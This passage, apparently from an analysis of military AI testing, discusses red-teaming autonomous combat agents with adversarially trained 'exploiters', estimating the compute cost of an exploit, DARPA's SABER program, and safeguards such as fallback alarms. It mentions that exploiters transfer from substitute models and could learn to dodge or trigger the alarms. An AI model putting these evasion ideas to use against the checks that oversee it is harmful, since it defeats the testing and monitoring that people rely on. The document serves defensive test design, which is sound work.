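5. The developers retrain the agent or change its rules. The testers check that it still performs well in ordinary fights and replay every exploit found so far.
6. A new set of exploiters, which have never met the earlier versions, attacks the repaired system, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

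Freezing the rules along with the network matters because an exploit can depend on either, as KataGo's rule against early passing showed. Nathaniel Bastian, a DARPA program manager, makes a broader point in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He says that work on attacks has concentrated too much on the model, although an enemy can also interfere with the sensors, data links and surroundings.

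The exploiters should start training from different points. Starting from random behavior worked against the simulated robots, while assigning human strategies worked against the copy of AlphaStar. Some should continue training from earlier successful exploiters, because an enemy may have those too, and in Go this often beat a repaired program with little compute.

Testers should limit an exploiter to what a real enemy could do. They should also penalize it for losing aircraft, since a maneuver that confuses the agent but destroys the attacker half the time may be worthless to a fighter pilot. The same maneuver could still be useful to someone flying cheap drones, so testers should record how many aircraft the exploiter lost for each one it shot down.

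In the main series, the exploiters would have a copy of the agent. An enemy may not have one, but the testers can measure how much difference that makes. In a second series, they can train exploiters against a substitute, such as an agent that another company trained in another simulator, and then try the exploits on the real agent. If these work nearly as well as the exploits from the main series, keeping the software secret provides very little protection.

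The human experts are there to find out whether an exploit is a memorized sequence or a general idea that an enemy could use against other systems, as Kellin Pelrine did in Go. They need much more time than Banger had in five fights against Falco. The testers should also count the experts' attempts, because an exploit that takes an expert many tries to reproduce is less useful to an enemy.

Some exploits will be too dangerous to test in flight. The X-62A and its human opponents came no closer than about 2,000 feet, so a flight test under similar limits could not check an exploit that works at 300 feet. Testers would have to check those exploits in a simulator with realistic sensor errors and report that they did so.

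The people who search for exploits should not work for the people who fix them. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that repeated tuning can fit a weapon to the conditions of its own validation tests. In their example, a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe might do badly in the tropics. Likewise, developers who know the exploiters well could end up with an agent that resists those exploiters and few others.

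### Reporting the cost of an attack

The most useful result of such a test is an estimate of what it costs to beat the agent. Suppose the testers say that an exploiter has succeeded if it wins at least half of 1,000 new fights against the frozen agent. They train 34 exploiters with three different budgets and get these invented results:

| Computation per exploiter | Exploiters trained | Exploiters that succeeded | Estimated cost of one exploit |
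|---|---|---|---|
| 100 processor days | 20 | 0 | No estimate |
| 500 processor days | 10 | 2 | 2,500 processor days |
| 2,000 processor days | 4 | 3 | About 2,700 processor days |

The last column divides the computation per exploiter by the share that succeeded. If one attempt in five works, an enemy will need five attempts on average, or 5 × 500 = 2,500 processor-days. Someone with a copy of the agent and a hundred processors could expect to beat it after about 25 days. These figures are rough because they come from a few attempts, and a better method might need far less computation.

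The first row looks like good news, but it shows very little. If each short attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that all 20 fail is

(1 − s)^20

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − s)^20, which stays above 5% until s reaches about 14%. Twenty failures are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that works one time in seven. An enemy using that method would need about 720 processor days on average to succeed, just over a third of the 2,000 the testers used without success. The testers would need about 300 failures in a row to push s below 1%. Even then, the bound would apply only to this method with this budget. It would not cover longer attempts, which may succeed after a long stall, as the original ring adversary did.

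A pass mark would discard most of this information. If a weapon passed whenever testers found no exploit within 500 processor days, developers would have a reason to retrain it only until the familiar exploiters failed. Commanders would learn that the weapon had passed, but not whether finding an exploit takes 600 processor days or 600,000. That matters because enemies have different budgets. Academic researchers could afford the ring attack on KataGo, which would be a trivial expense for a state.

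The report should therefore give the cost of finding the exploit, the exploiters' access, their win rate and losses, the number of human attempts, and whether anyone reproduced the exploit outside the simulator. It should also be dated, because the same exploit will probably cost less a year later as computation gets cheaper and training methods improve.

### What DARPA's red team is meant to test

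The Pentagon has a program that attacks military AI as an enemy would, although it targets a different kind of weakness. DARPA's *SABER* says researchers have demonstrated attacks on AI mostly under carefully controlled conditions, so the risks to systems on the battlefield remain largely unknown. A separate DARPA article adds that the attackers in those demonstrations usually had full access to the AI's inner workings. SABER is supposed to build an exemplary red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. Its members would combine physical tricks such as decoys with hacking, jamming and attacks designed for AI.

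*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to prospective contractors, describes the plan for a two-year program with two nine-month exercises. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself across country while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a drone flies a reconnaissance or strike mission without a human controller, and the red team tries to make the mission fail.

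Both exercises target what the machine perceives. DARPA says in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the focus is on discriminative AI, which sorts what it senses into categories. SABER could therefore reveal that a drone mistakes a decoy for a tank, but it has no opponent that learns to outmaneuver the drone, which a test of tactics learned through self-play would need.

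SABER's scoring is closer to the cost measure. The red team's effectiveness is

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and money needed to create the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. For the drone, the slides give the mission failure rate as the numerator of P, but this would lower the red team's score as its attacks improved, so the intended numerator is presumably the success rate under attack. The plan's final goal for each exercise is to raise R by 40% over nine months.

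Counting time and money is sensible, but combining everything in one number can hide what a commander needs to know. With equal weights, R is 3.3 both for an attack that cuts a vehicle's speed by 60% with T = 0.3 and C = 0.2, and for one that cuts it by only 20% with T and C both at 0.05. The first could stop a mission and the second probably would not, so the three figures should also appear separately.

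These documents set out a plan and predate the exercises. According to Bastian's slides, in March 2025 the Pentagon had no guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no suitable place for them to practice.

### Who would run the tests

The Pentagon was also short of people to oversee its AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, and that the council for this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials told GAO that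 AI weapons and other projects don't always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely.

The Senate committee's draft would make the operational test office responsible for confirming that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association points out. The Pentagon's AI office, which issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, has lost some independence. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). That under secretary is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development.

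The testing rules are partly out of date. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) examined whether they support the Pentagon's plans to get weapons to the troops faster, and found that they do not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports 13 recommendations for improving them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly complain that certification in general developed around conventional weapons and offers few measures suited to AI.

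Autonomous weapons are coming quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Training exploiters takes more computing power than labor, so a small staff could run a large search. But people still have to build a realistic simulator, judge whether an exploit would work in the air, and tell a general when a weapon he wants has a flaw.

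### Protection against flaws that testing misses

Any practical search will miss some exploits, so an air force also has to limit the damage they can do. Every way of doing this has drawbacks and can introduce new weaknesses.

An air force could fly several different policies in the same fleet, chosen to share as few exploits as possible. Testers can check for shared exploits with little computation by playing each exploit they find against all the other candidates. But each policy needs its own search for exploits. If five policies split 15,000 processor days of searching, each gets 3,000, and finding no exploit in one of them is weaker evidence that it has none. The fleet will usually also be weaker in ordinary fights, because only one of the five policies can be the best.

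Another option is to fix flaws quickly once an enemy has used them. The directive encourages this by requiring tests of whether a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly. It also requires retesting after a change, which slows the fix. In the earlier example, the defender had 25 days to notice and fix each flaw, and retesting with three weeks of attacks by fresh exploiters would take up most of that time.

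Skipping the search makes a repair faster but may let a new flaw through. Suppose a careful repair takes 25 days and the enemy then needs 40 days to beat the new version. The enemy has a working exploit 38% of the time (25/65). A rushed repair takes eight days. It lowers that share to 29% (8/28) if the enemy needs 20 days to beat the new version, but raises it to 44% (8/18) if the enemy needs only ten. Rushing is better if the enemy needs more than about 13 days. A compromise would be to test the update against all the known exploits immediately, which takes little computation, then send it to part of the fleet and let new exploiters attack it while those aircraft fly.

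Limiting where an agent may act can keep it out of situations its training and testing did not cover. The directive already requires weapons to finish an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator. An air force could add limits on altitude, weather or the number of enemy aircraft. KataGo's resistance to exploits on very small boards suggests a smaller problem can be much safer, though few combat tasks will be that small.

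An enemy who discovers the limits can stay where the aircraft may not follow, or drive the aircraft toward the edge and attack as it turns back, much as Banger tried to use the minimum altitude against Falco. This is another reason to include the limits in the frozen system that exploiters attack.

The remaining option is to hand control to a person or a simpler system when something looks wrong. Suppose an alarm goes off in 80% of fights in which the enemy uses an exploit and in 5% of ordinary fights. Assume that the fallback then does as well as the slower system in the earlier example, which won 70% of ordinary fights and 60% against the exploit. The fast agent on its own won 95% and 20%. The win rates with the alarm are

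ordinary fights: 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% ≈ 94%

fights with the exploit: 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% = 52%

The alarm lowers the aircraft's win rate by about one point in ordinary fights and raises it by 32 points against the exploit. An enemy might learn to set off the alarm on purpose, but the aircraft would still win as often as the slower system does.

This calculation optimistically assumes that the fallback takes over while the fight is still winnable. An alarm based on KataGo's estimate of its chances would usually have come too late. An alarm triggered by unfamiliar situations might go off sooner, as Gleave and colleagues suggested for the simulated robots, but an exploiter could learn to avoid setting off that one too.

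A weapon may also be unable to reach a human operator. The drone in SABER's second exercise flies itself because an enemy could jam its link to the operator, and jamming is likely in any fight where the enemy is likely to use exploits. Simple onboard rules, such as turning away and heading home, work without a link and without delay. But an enemy can predict those rules and wait along the drone's route.
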